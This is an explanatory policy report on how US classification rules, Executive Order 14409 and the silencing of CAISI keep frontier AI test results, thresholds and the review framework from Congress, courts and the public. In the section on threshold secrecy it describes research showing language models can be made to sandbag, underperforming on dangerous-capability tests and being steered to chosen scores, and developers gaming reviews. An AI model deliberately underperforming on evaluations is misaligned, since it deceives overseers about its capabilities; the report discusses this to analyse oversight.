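# Classification as a barrier to legislative and public scrutiny of AI progress claims

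## What the US government keeps secret about frontier AI tests, and who may see it

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time, currently those of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Governments test them before and after release, largely because a model that helps a programmer find flaws in software can also help a criminal or a foreign army find them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of roughly thirty people in the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies. In 2026 the federal government ordered a classified test of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's code-breaking and signals intelligence service, decides which models are powerful enough to matter. The government also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models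 it tests. In August it finished a set of rules for reviewing models before release but kept them secret.

Those decisions matter outside the testing world because much of the argument over AI policy rests on claims about what the newest models can do. An urgency claim is a statement that AI capabilities are advancing so fast, or are already so dangerous, that action cannot wait. Anthropic made one in April 2026, when it said its new model Mythos was too good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities to release publicly, according to Hadas Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*. The administration acted on a similar worry in June, when it used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily suspend its newest models. Legislators, judges and voters need records to check such claims. Some of those records are now classified, and the government or a company withholds others that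 are not.

### How information becomes classified

The government classifies information by formally marking it as damaging to national security if disclosed, and only authorised people may see it. Presidents set most of the classification rules by executive order, and can amend or replace them by signing another. Barack Obama signed the modern rules, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009, and they were still in force when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

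The Obama order has three levels of classification. Officials mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. They must be able to identify or describe the damage, though they need not publish the description. The information must also concern one of the subjects listed in the order. A test of hacking ability fits easily under two of them: scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security.

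Only a few people may make the initial decision to classify information: the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and subordinates to whom those officials delegate the power in writing. Everyone else with access classifies "derivatively", so anyone who writes a memo drawing on a Secret document must mark the memo Secret. One decision about a test can therefore make spreadsheets, slides and emails classified even though their authors never judged whether release would do harm.

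Under the same order, officials may not classify information to conceal a violation of law, to spare an agency embarrassment, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify something, they should leave it unclassified. Overclassification means classifying information whose release would do no real damage, or marking it at a higher level than it needs.

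A person who wants to read a classified document normally needs a security clearance, an official finding that he or she may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. The reader must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which means that the reader's duties require that particular item. An army logistics officer with a Top Secret clearance, for example, has no claim to see how the NSA scores an AI model. Members of Congress and federal judges are eligible for access because of their office, without a clearance investigation, but they may still not be shown a particular document. Congressional staff need clearances like other employees.

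### Why a government score can be secret when a company's report is not

Officials may classify only information that the US government owns, controls, or produces, or that others produce for it. Of the classification rules, this one affects AI testing most in practice, because the same model can go through two sets of tests.

If the NSA tests a new model on its own set of hacking tasks, an authorised official can classify the score because the government produced it. A developer may also run similar tasks on its own computers and at its own expense. The government does not own, commission or control the developer's report, so the developer may publish all of it, only the favourable parts, or nothing. Anthropic, for example, needed no official's permission to describe Mythos as dangerous in April.

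Some statutes make exceptions. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on nuclear weapons design no matter who produced it, and the Invention Secrecy Act lets the government forbid a patent applicant from disclosing an invention. Neither gives officials a general power to restrict a company's measurements of how well its model can hack.

A developer has less freedom once it accepts government information in return. If officials show a cleared employee the NSA's score, the score remains government information and the employee may not repeat it. The company could then keep advertising its own result while legally barred from disclosing an official result that contradicts it. An official could also hint at an alarming classified score, and the company could not publish that score to rebut him.

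Much of what the public cannot see has never been classified. Information is unclassified but withheld when it has no classification marking and the government or a company declines to release it. The official who holds it could publish it immediately, without a declassification review. Commercially confidential information is a company's trade secrets and similar business material, such as a model's numerical weights, its training data and the weak points of its safeguards. When a company gives such material to an agency, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose it without legal authority, though the company may waive the protection. A single test file could contain all of these kinds of information, including both an NSA score and a developer's engineering notes.

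### The testing agreements of May 2026

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. Its first agreements, made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, points out that the agreements made no provision for public transparency on the testing. The government was therefore testing models without a duty to publish before any classified benchmark existed.

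On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and testing models before and after public release. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Evaluators from other agencies may take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms.

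The agreements also made classified work part of CAISI's ordinary business, though how much is uncertain. The announcement said only that they "support testing in classified environments", but Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* stated outright that the models would be tested there. Testing in a secure setting does not by itself make every finding classified. Testers may use such a setting because the tasks come from classified sources, or because a model without safeguards needs to be kept secure.

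CAISI added that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. But NIST's list of the center's publications includes only a handful of model evaluations. Before the May announcement, CAISI had published reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025 and on 1 May 2026, and on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its predecessor had published results of joint pre-release tests with its British counterpart. Most of the 40-odd evaluations were therefore out of public view before the White House intervened. Nobody has said how many of them contain classified material, how many contain company secrets, and how many CAISI could easily have released.

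The announcement was on the Commerce Department's website for less than a week. The link first returned an error and then redirected to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Sources told Hadas Gold that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign.

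### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the three-page order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns the defence of government computers. Section 3 covers the testing of frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to build a new process. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI.

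The process begins with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. The departments must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Section 3 does not call for a secret measure of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or of how far AI is speeding up AI research. No one can therefore cite a classified benchmark under this order to support a claim of urgency on either subject, though agencies may hold secret evidence from elsewhere.

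The director of the NSA then decides the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and Pentagon officials. The order doesn't give a number for this level or describe it. In July the Congressional Research Service listed the missing definition among the matters that Congress might want to consider, and warned that narrow criteria could leave important models outside the review.

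The departments may then share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The passage does not define "appropriate", and it is unclear who decides. In a letter released by his office, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, read the passage as giving the NSA director the choice (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). On a stricter reading, the director may only designate models, and the departments running the process decide together what to share. The inclusion of researchers would allow officials to show results to people outside both government and the companies.

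The order uses the word "classified" to describe the benchmarking process, so it is hard to say whether an individual model's score is classified too. A score from a classified test would often take on the test's marking, particularly if the score revealed the tasks. But officials could also write an unclassified summary, and they would have to do something similar before sharing a result with a developer's engineers or a university researcher who held no clearance.

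The second half of the process is a voluntary review framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose trusted partners. These partners are organisations that receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. In the text, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe them as a wait before public release, which is a later point. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* mentioned a previous draft with a 90-day window.

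Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property, insider risk and nondisclosure. These protect the company's material and would keep much of a review private even if none of it were classified. The Congressional Research Service expected participating companies to face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A developer would have commercial reasons to want every answer kept confidential.

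The section closes by ruling out any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. More important for scrutiny, it does not require anyone to report test results to Congress, notify a committee when the NSA designates a model, or publish an annual count of the models reviewed. Congress keeps its ordinary powers to ask and to legislate, but nothing in the order requires anyone to volunteer the information, and a committee that does not know a model has been through the process may not know to ask.

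Three days later Trump signed a companion directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. It orders the NSA, the director of national intelligence and two cabinet secretaries to work with industry to secure data centres and advanced AI. That work could include joint testing. This gave the intelligence agencies a second way to learn about frontier models, without going through the Commerce Department.

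### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo, summarising the *Journal*, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was to continue testing and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI already did. The public knows of the instruction only through unnamed sources. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston answered the *Journal* with a general remark that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

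In August, Hadas Gold's sources told her that the White House had ordered CAISI to stop all communication with the public and even to stop meeting with other agencies, which seems to conflict with the *Journal*'s account of continued cooperation. She also reported that officials disagreed about who should do the testing. Some favoured the NSA, while others replied that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

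No statute protected CAISI from an order of this kind. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explained that CAISI's responsibilities, including managing the voluntary agreements, are not codified in law. The White House could silence it with an instruction, and could presumably reverse that with another.

CAISI's next publications show that the halt was narrower in practice than the first reports implied. On 17 July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. It rated the model equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Both American models had been on the market for months. Six days later, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint report on a newer model from Moonshot AI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi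 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The Kimi K3 report is a good example of what the government was willing to publish. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the worst outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The written findings do not name the American models behind those averages. Readers learn that some American systems can nearly complete a simulated corporate break-in, but they cannot tell which company's models produced the score or compare it with that company's own report.

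CAISI also published an assessment of a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, released in August. As of early December, the NIST list had no assessment of a named American model from the months after the June instruction. The government may be content to show that Chinese models lag but reluctant to publish on American ones. A simpler possible explanation is that anyone can download these Chinese models, while CAISI tests American models under agreements with confidentiality terms. The public record does not show whether one or both explanations are correct.

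Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models became thinner, according to Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in those models, a subject the administration had told it to study in the AI Action Plan. He asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why CAISI could not publish its model assessments. In June, Budd had asked for CAISI's research to be made public "to the extent possible". Both men cited press reports of the halt, which suggests, but does not prove, that no one had briefed them on it privately.

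### The framework nobody outside has read

The departments finished the review framework by their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The Next Web reported that the benchmark and the threshold are classified, and that officials share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate". It also reported that the framework is unclassified but that the White House declined to release it. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

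The government has not claimed that releasing the framework's text would damage national security, so the case for keeping a list of hacking tasks secret does not automatically extend to it. The text may describe procedure, such as whom a developer contacts, how long officials keep a model, and who chooses the trusted partners. It may also contain commercial terms or passages that point towards the classified threshold, but outsiders cannot tell which of these it includes.

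Some companies know more about the framework than the public does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, and the administration said it was talking to "many more" firms. On 4 August, companies came to Washington to go over the document. According to sources cited in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended. The article called the document a current draft and left open whether it was final, although the White House had said the day before that it was.

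The developers had seen the framework, but people familiar with the matter told Hadas Gold later that month that there was still much confusion inside the AI companies, including over which types of models the government would review. This would be expected if the companies had the procedure but not the threshold. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the text.

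### The SI Force and the position in December 2026

In the autumn, control over the testing moved closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the change to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that by 8 November CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and raised concerns about the center's independence.

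In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has resumed some of its publications, so a total ban on speaking to the public, if there was one, has lapsed. The NIST list includes guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from a model's help.

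A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), now coordinates federal AI policy. Trump put it under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, at the start of October. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump promised that it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). Clayton's leadership does not make the task force's work classified, but he also oversees agencies that normally work in secret.

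The SI Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock that runs to about mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, it commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on AI risk in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to Ashley Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Semafor, 2026). The SI Force also told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

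On 3 December the White House published dates for commitments that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had made in a September accord. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, by 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not one of the six companies.

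The auditors' findings could become a new source of public evidence, or they could remain unpublished. Under the ownership rule in the Obama order, when an auditor works for a developer and examines the developer's own material, the findings are private information, which officials cannot classify unless the audit draws on government secrets. The companies would be free to publish these findings, but the five commitments do not require them to, and the auditors have no deadline. The roadmap is the only item on the schedule that a company has promised to announce.

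### Who can see what

The table below shows who has access, according to the public record in December 2026. "Results" means scores on the classified benchmark and CAISI's unpublished tests of American models; the reports on Chinese models are public. "Participants" means the developers that have joined the review framework and the trusted partners that receive models early. "Unknown" means no public record shows whether the group has had access. It does not mean officials have refused access. The entries for the White House and the NSA are inferred from their roles in running the process.

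The rows for Congress, the states and the courts are full of unknowns. Cleared committee members and staff are eligible to see classified results, but Executive Order 14409 creates no channel for giving them the results. The order mentions state authorities in a passage on giving them cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A state might therefore use a model whose federal test results its regulators had never seen. A judge would normally see the material only in a case, such as a suit under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, subject to listed exemptions.

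| Who | Benchmark | Threshold | Results | Framework text | Names of participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House and NSA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CAISI | Unknown | Unknown | Its own tests, yes; classified benchmark, unknown | Unknown | Unknown, beyond its own testing agreements |
| Developers | Unknown | Only "as appropriate" | Only "as appropriate" | Yes, for some companies | Partly |
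| Cleared committee members and staff | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, beyond press reports |
| Other members of Congress | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, beyond press reports |
| State regulators | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, beyond press reports |
| Judges | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, beyond press reports |
| The public | No | No | No | No, as of 10 September | Partly, from press reports of who attended meetings |

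## The case for keeping test results secret

Officials have offered only a partial defence of the secrecy around AI testing. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. The official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) gave no reason for keeping the unclassified review framework private except that the government need not broadcast everything unclassified. In August, the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's part in the testing programme but did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

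The best evidence that there is something worth hiding came in December and concerned encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank logins and private messages unreadable to outsiders. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing faster than expected on problems that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal it.

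The findings stayed secret for months, until the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director disclosed on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in use. They added that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

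Supporters of secrecy can draw on five arguments, each covering a different part of the record: the test items, the scores, the threshold at which a model counts as covered, the rules of procedure, and the names of participants.

### What results could teach an attacker

The usual name for this risk, "information hazard," comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). The term refers to the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of the kinds he described matter for AI tests. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard can arise without such details, because learning that something can be done may be enough to start someone working on it. An attention hazard arises when experts' interest reveals which of many public possibilities is worth pursuing.

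Suppose a government tester gives a new model the code of a free software library that thousands of apps use to play video. The model finds nine flaws that nobody knew about and writes working attacks for four of them. The tester now has a list of flaws, a method and a score, and could publish any of them.

On the day of release, the list of flaws would be by far the most dangerous part of the test results. It gives each flaw's location in the code and the input that triggers it, so an attacker would not need AI. The danger shrinks as the software library's maintainers repair the flaws and users install the new version, although some hospital machines and old phones will go years without it.

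The method consists of the tester's instructions to the model, the software tools connected to it, and the procedure for checking whether an attack worked. It does not include any particular flaw in the video library, but an attacker could use it on other programs, and no patch would make it useless. Someone with a weaker model downloaded for free might gain the most. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ranked models by their ability to attack networks and warned that "evaluating models in isolation materially understates the risk", because the danger comes from the model together with its tools and its freedom to act.

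An attacker who sees only the score, nine flaws found and four exploited, learns that the task is possible and which model is worth buying, copying or stealing. This idea hazard is mild, particularly if the model's maker has been advertising the same skill. The hazard grows if the tester also names the library, because every reader then knows where to look.

Anthropic drew a similar line with Mythos in April. It announced the model's hacking ability and gave access to 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their own software. The White House then opposed extending access to another 70, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Neither Anthropic nor the White House treated the announcement itself as something to contain.

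The security argument therefore justifies withholding lists of flaws until users have had time to patch, and withholding methods for longer. It also justifies withholding test items that came from classified sources. It gives some reason to hide the names of trusted partners, because a spy who wants an unreleased model would like to know which power company has a copy. It is a weak reason to withhold an overall score and a weaker one to withhold rules of procedure. The procedural terms that have leaked seem of little use to a thief. They include storing submitted models in high-security environments and keeping detailed logs of who opens them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

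Critics of even this much secrecy can point out that scores already circulate. Booz Allen's ranking is public, and CAISI published the average results of leading American models in its report on Kimi K3. But Booz Allen's update covered recently released models, while the government also tests unreleased ones, often with their safeguards reduced. A foreign intelligence service could use an official score for such a model to decide which company's network to break into, months before the product goes on sale. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has voiced the fear behind this argument. He said in October that China relies on a "fast follow" strategy of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and that American companies need to secure their systems if the country is to stay ahead (Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*). The argument for secrecy is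 much weaker once a model is released, because anyone can then pay to test it.

Another complaint is that secrecy leaves defenders guessing. The December warning caused confusion, and experts had to urge calm (Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Security researcher Christopher Soghoian objected that the government would not say which encryption was weak, while the people who could explain it stayed quiet (Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer whom the two companies cited in their statement, argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

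She may well be right, but a delay can be useful even if the adversary eventually reaches the same result. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that publishing a software flaw often helps the defence because the maintainers can fix it quickly, but that publication favours the attacker where a fix is slow or impossible. Encryption falls between these cases because a replacement exists but takes years to install everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the changeover of their own systems from several years out to the first half of 2027. Keeping the details secret gives others time to do the same, and they can start without knowing what the weakness is. However, this argument supports secrecy only until the old encryption is gone, after which the details are of historical interest.

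The same argument can apply beyond test results. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Such rules would extend government secrecy to work the company is now free to publish.

### Keeping the questions out of the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If a test and its answers are online, a model may have memorised them, and its score then measures recall. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen without cheating, because a developer may include the test in the training data by accident, or may tune a model on tasks so similar to the published ones that the result no longer carries over to other tasks.

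In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote about a thousand new problems to match a popular public set in style and difficulty, and gave both sets to the same models. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little difference. Because contamination varies between models, a tester needs fresh questions to find out whether it has affected a given score.

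Hacking tests are especially vulnerable to published answers because, when a flaw becomes public, programmers publish the repair and researchers often explain how the attack worked. A test that uses known flaws may therefore reward a model whose training data included the explanation. Testers also reveal the questions to the developer if they send their tasks to a model on the developer's own servers. That gives CAISI and the NSA a sound reason to test in a closed environment, whether or not the tasks are dangerous.

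These arguments justify withholding the test items, their answers, and any transcript from which a reader could reconstruct them, but they don't justify withholding scores. Examination boards keep their papers secret until the exam and publish the marks afterwards. CAISI and the British institute did much the same in their report on Kimi K3. Contamination is also no reason to withhold the threshold, the framework's text or the names of participants. Even the items need protection only while they are in use, and a tester can publish a retired batch as a sample.

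Secrecy denies outsiders the chance to find out that a test is bad. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was for years one of the standard measures of language models. Its questions were public, so Aryo Gema and colleagues were able to check a large sample by hand for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Similar errors in a classified benchmark could make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and no outside researcher would be able to notice.

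Defenders of secrecy can answer that a test can be checked without being published. Officials could bring in a few independent specialists, have them sign nondisclosure agreements, and let them publish a verdict on the test's quality. Executive Order 14409 allows this, but the argument is persuasive only if officials do it.

### A threshold that developers could aim below

If developers know both the test and the score that triggers a review, they can aim for a score just below it. They might stop training a little early, or submit a version that performs badly on hacking tasks and restore the skill later. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that deliberate underperformance is technically feasible. They made language models do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while performing normally on other tests, and found that they could steer models towards particular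 scores.

The argument for secrecy covers the threshold and the formula that combines results into a score. It may also cover some scores, because publishing them along with the list of covered models would gradually reveal the threshold. If a model with 62 points is covered and another with 58 is not, the threshold lies somewhere between them, and each new model can narrow that range. Officials could safely publish either the scores or the list alone. The argument does not apply to the types of skill that count, the steps of the review or the companies that take part.

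The weakest part of the case for secrecy is who gets to know the threshold. Officials may keep it from everyone except developers, who are the only people with a motive to stay just under it and could do so if they learned it before finishing a model. Officials could avoid this by telling a developer only whether its finished model is covered. But companies want to know early, while they can still plan around a review, and they can hardly comply with a threshold they don't know. The leaked definition doesn't help them much. It reportedly covers closed models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the White House briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either phrase (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank,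 called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

Keeping the threshold secret to prevent gaming makes sense only if the review has consequences. On paper the review is voluntary, so a developer who dislikes it can decline and has no need to game the number. In practice it does seem to have consequences. According to VandeHei, the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, there is a reason to keep the threshold secret, but the government is also doing something closer to regulation than the order describes.

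In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the company's engineers knew the official test well enough to write software that recognised it and cut pollution only during the test. A less predictable test would have been harder to cheat. But the legal limit was also public, so when researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars on ordinary roads, they could see that emissions were far above it. This case suggests that regulators gain more from hiding the details of a test than from hiding the limit.

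### What companies share in confidence

A developer knows things about an unreleased model that no official could discover alone, including where its safeguards fail. It may share less with the government if it expects that information to appear in a public report. After the encryption disclosures, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, wrote in a post quoted by VandeHei that "cooperation among these companies and the federal government is essential" to commercial leadership and national security. Cairncross has likewise said that balancing innovation and security "depends on our relationship with industry".

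The best-known precedent is in aviation, where NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers use it to report near misses and their own mistakes. Because NASA is not the regulator and removes the reporter's identity, people admit to errors that an inspector would probably never have heard about.

The argument for protecting what companies share in confidence supports withholding engineering details, weaknesses in safeguards, and plans for unannounced products. It can also justify withholding a participant's name while the existence of its model is a commercial secret. It does not justify withholding the classified threshold or the government's own rules, because no company supplied them. The case for withholding scores weakens once a model is released, because customers and rivals can then test it themselves.

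NASA can publish the anonymous aviation reports in a searchable public database without exposing the people who filed them, because removing a name is enough to hide one pilot among thousands. Removing names may not hide an AI company, since there are only half a dozen frontier developers and a few technical details would let any specialist guess whose model a report describes. Averaging results across several companies, as CAISI did in July, hides the source better but gives readers less information.

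A harder objection to answer is that companies have already accepted some publication. All five companies with testing agreements signed or kept them while CAISI or its predecessor was publishing results, and none seems to have demanded total silence as a condition of taking part. If the government can hold up a release, companies also have a strong reason to cooperate whether or not results are published. The candour argument is strongest when review is truly voluntary, but the argument for a hidden threshold is strongest when it isn't, so officials who rely on both have to explain which kind of review they are running.

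Still, the encryption episode gives them a decent answer. A government can demand test results because it knows that tests exist, but it could not have demanded the discovery of a weakness in encryption that nobody suspected. It heard about this one because the companies chose to report it. Confidentiality probably matters most for information that officials do not know to ask for. Yet the companies needed only time and some control over the details. They supported telling the public within months, having consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

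### Oversight by members who can see the material

The last argument is the traditional defence of government secrecy in a democracy, that elected representatives can examine secrets on voters' behalf. Voters cannot inspect spy satellites or codes either, but they elect members of Congress, some of whom sit on committees that see classified material. The National Security Act requires the intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities. Since the NSA decides which models are covered, supporters can argue that AI testing falls within one of the few parts of government where Congress has a standing right to be told secrets.

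Unlike the other four, this argument does not depend on the harm a particular document might do. It could make withholding any of the five parts of the record tolerable, provided that officials had a separate reason to classify that part. It cannot justify withholding the framework's unclassified text, because congressional access to Top Secret files does not make an unclassified document dangerous for citizens to read.

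Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under a civilian-led framework, told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan. Even people who trust the intelligence committees have some reason to agree with her. Models that companies sell to schools, banks and hospitals affect the work of a dozen other committees, whose members may not have a "need to know" as the NSA defines it. It is also unclear whether scoring a private company's product counts as an intelligence activity under the Act, and Executive Order 14409 adds no reporting duty.

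Supporters of the present system can reply that the committees don't have to wait until officials are required to report to them. The committees can request a briefing, call Clayton to testify, or write a reporting requirement into the annual intelligence bill. If they did, the argument for secrecy would be stronger than it is when members are merely eligible to be briefed, but it would still depend on whether members can test what officials tell them in a closed briefing.

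## The case that secrecy puts urgency claims beyond checking

Most critics of the secrecy accept part of the case for it. On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the review framework. They wanted to know its standards, requirements, structure and operation, but conceded that there "may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a policy group that favours enforceable federal rules for AI, organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute to consumer groups such as Public Citizen.

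Some of these organisations fear that officials will approve dangerous models and others that officials will block harmless ones, but neither side can find out what is happening. They also make different complaints about secrecy: that nobody can hold the reviewers to account, that the largest developers gain an unfair advantage, and that officials and companies can make claims about AI that nobody else can test. Publishing the rules would largely answer the first two complaints, but it would not let anyone test a claim about what a particular model can do.

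### Reviewers whom nobody can hold to account

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, is suing for the framework's text. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee programmes whose terms it has not seen, and that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." An excluded company cannot learn why, and voters cannot tell whether officials chose the trusted partners on merit or as a favour. The group did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government refused in October to release the text, partly on national security grounds. The White House's August statement that the text was unclassified therefore no longer settles whether national security secrecy applies to it.

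Chris McGuire, who works on China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling". He wrote in a post that Forlini quoted that the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Secrecy weakens voluntary rules because public pressure is one of the few things that can hold a company to them, and the public cannot apply that pressure without knowing what the rules are.

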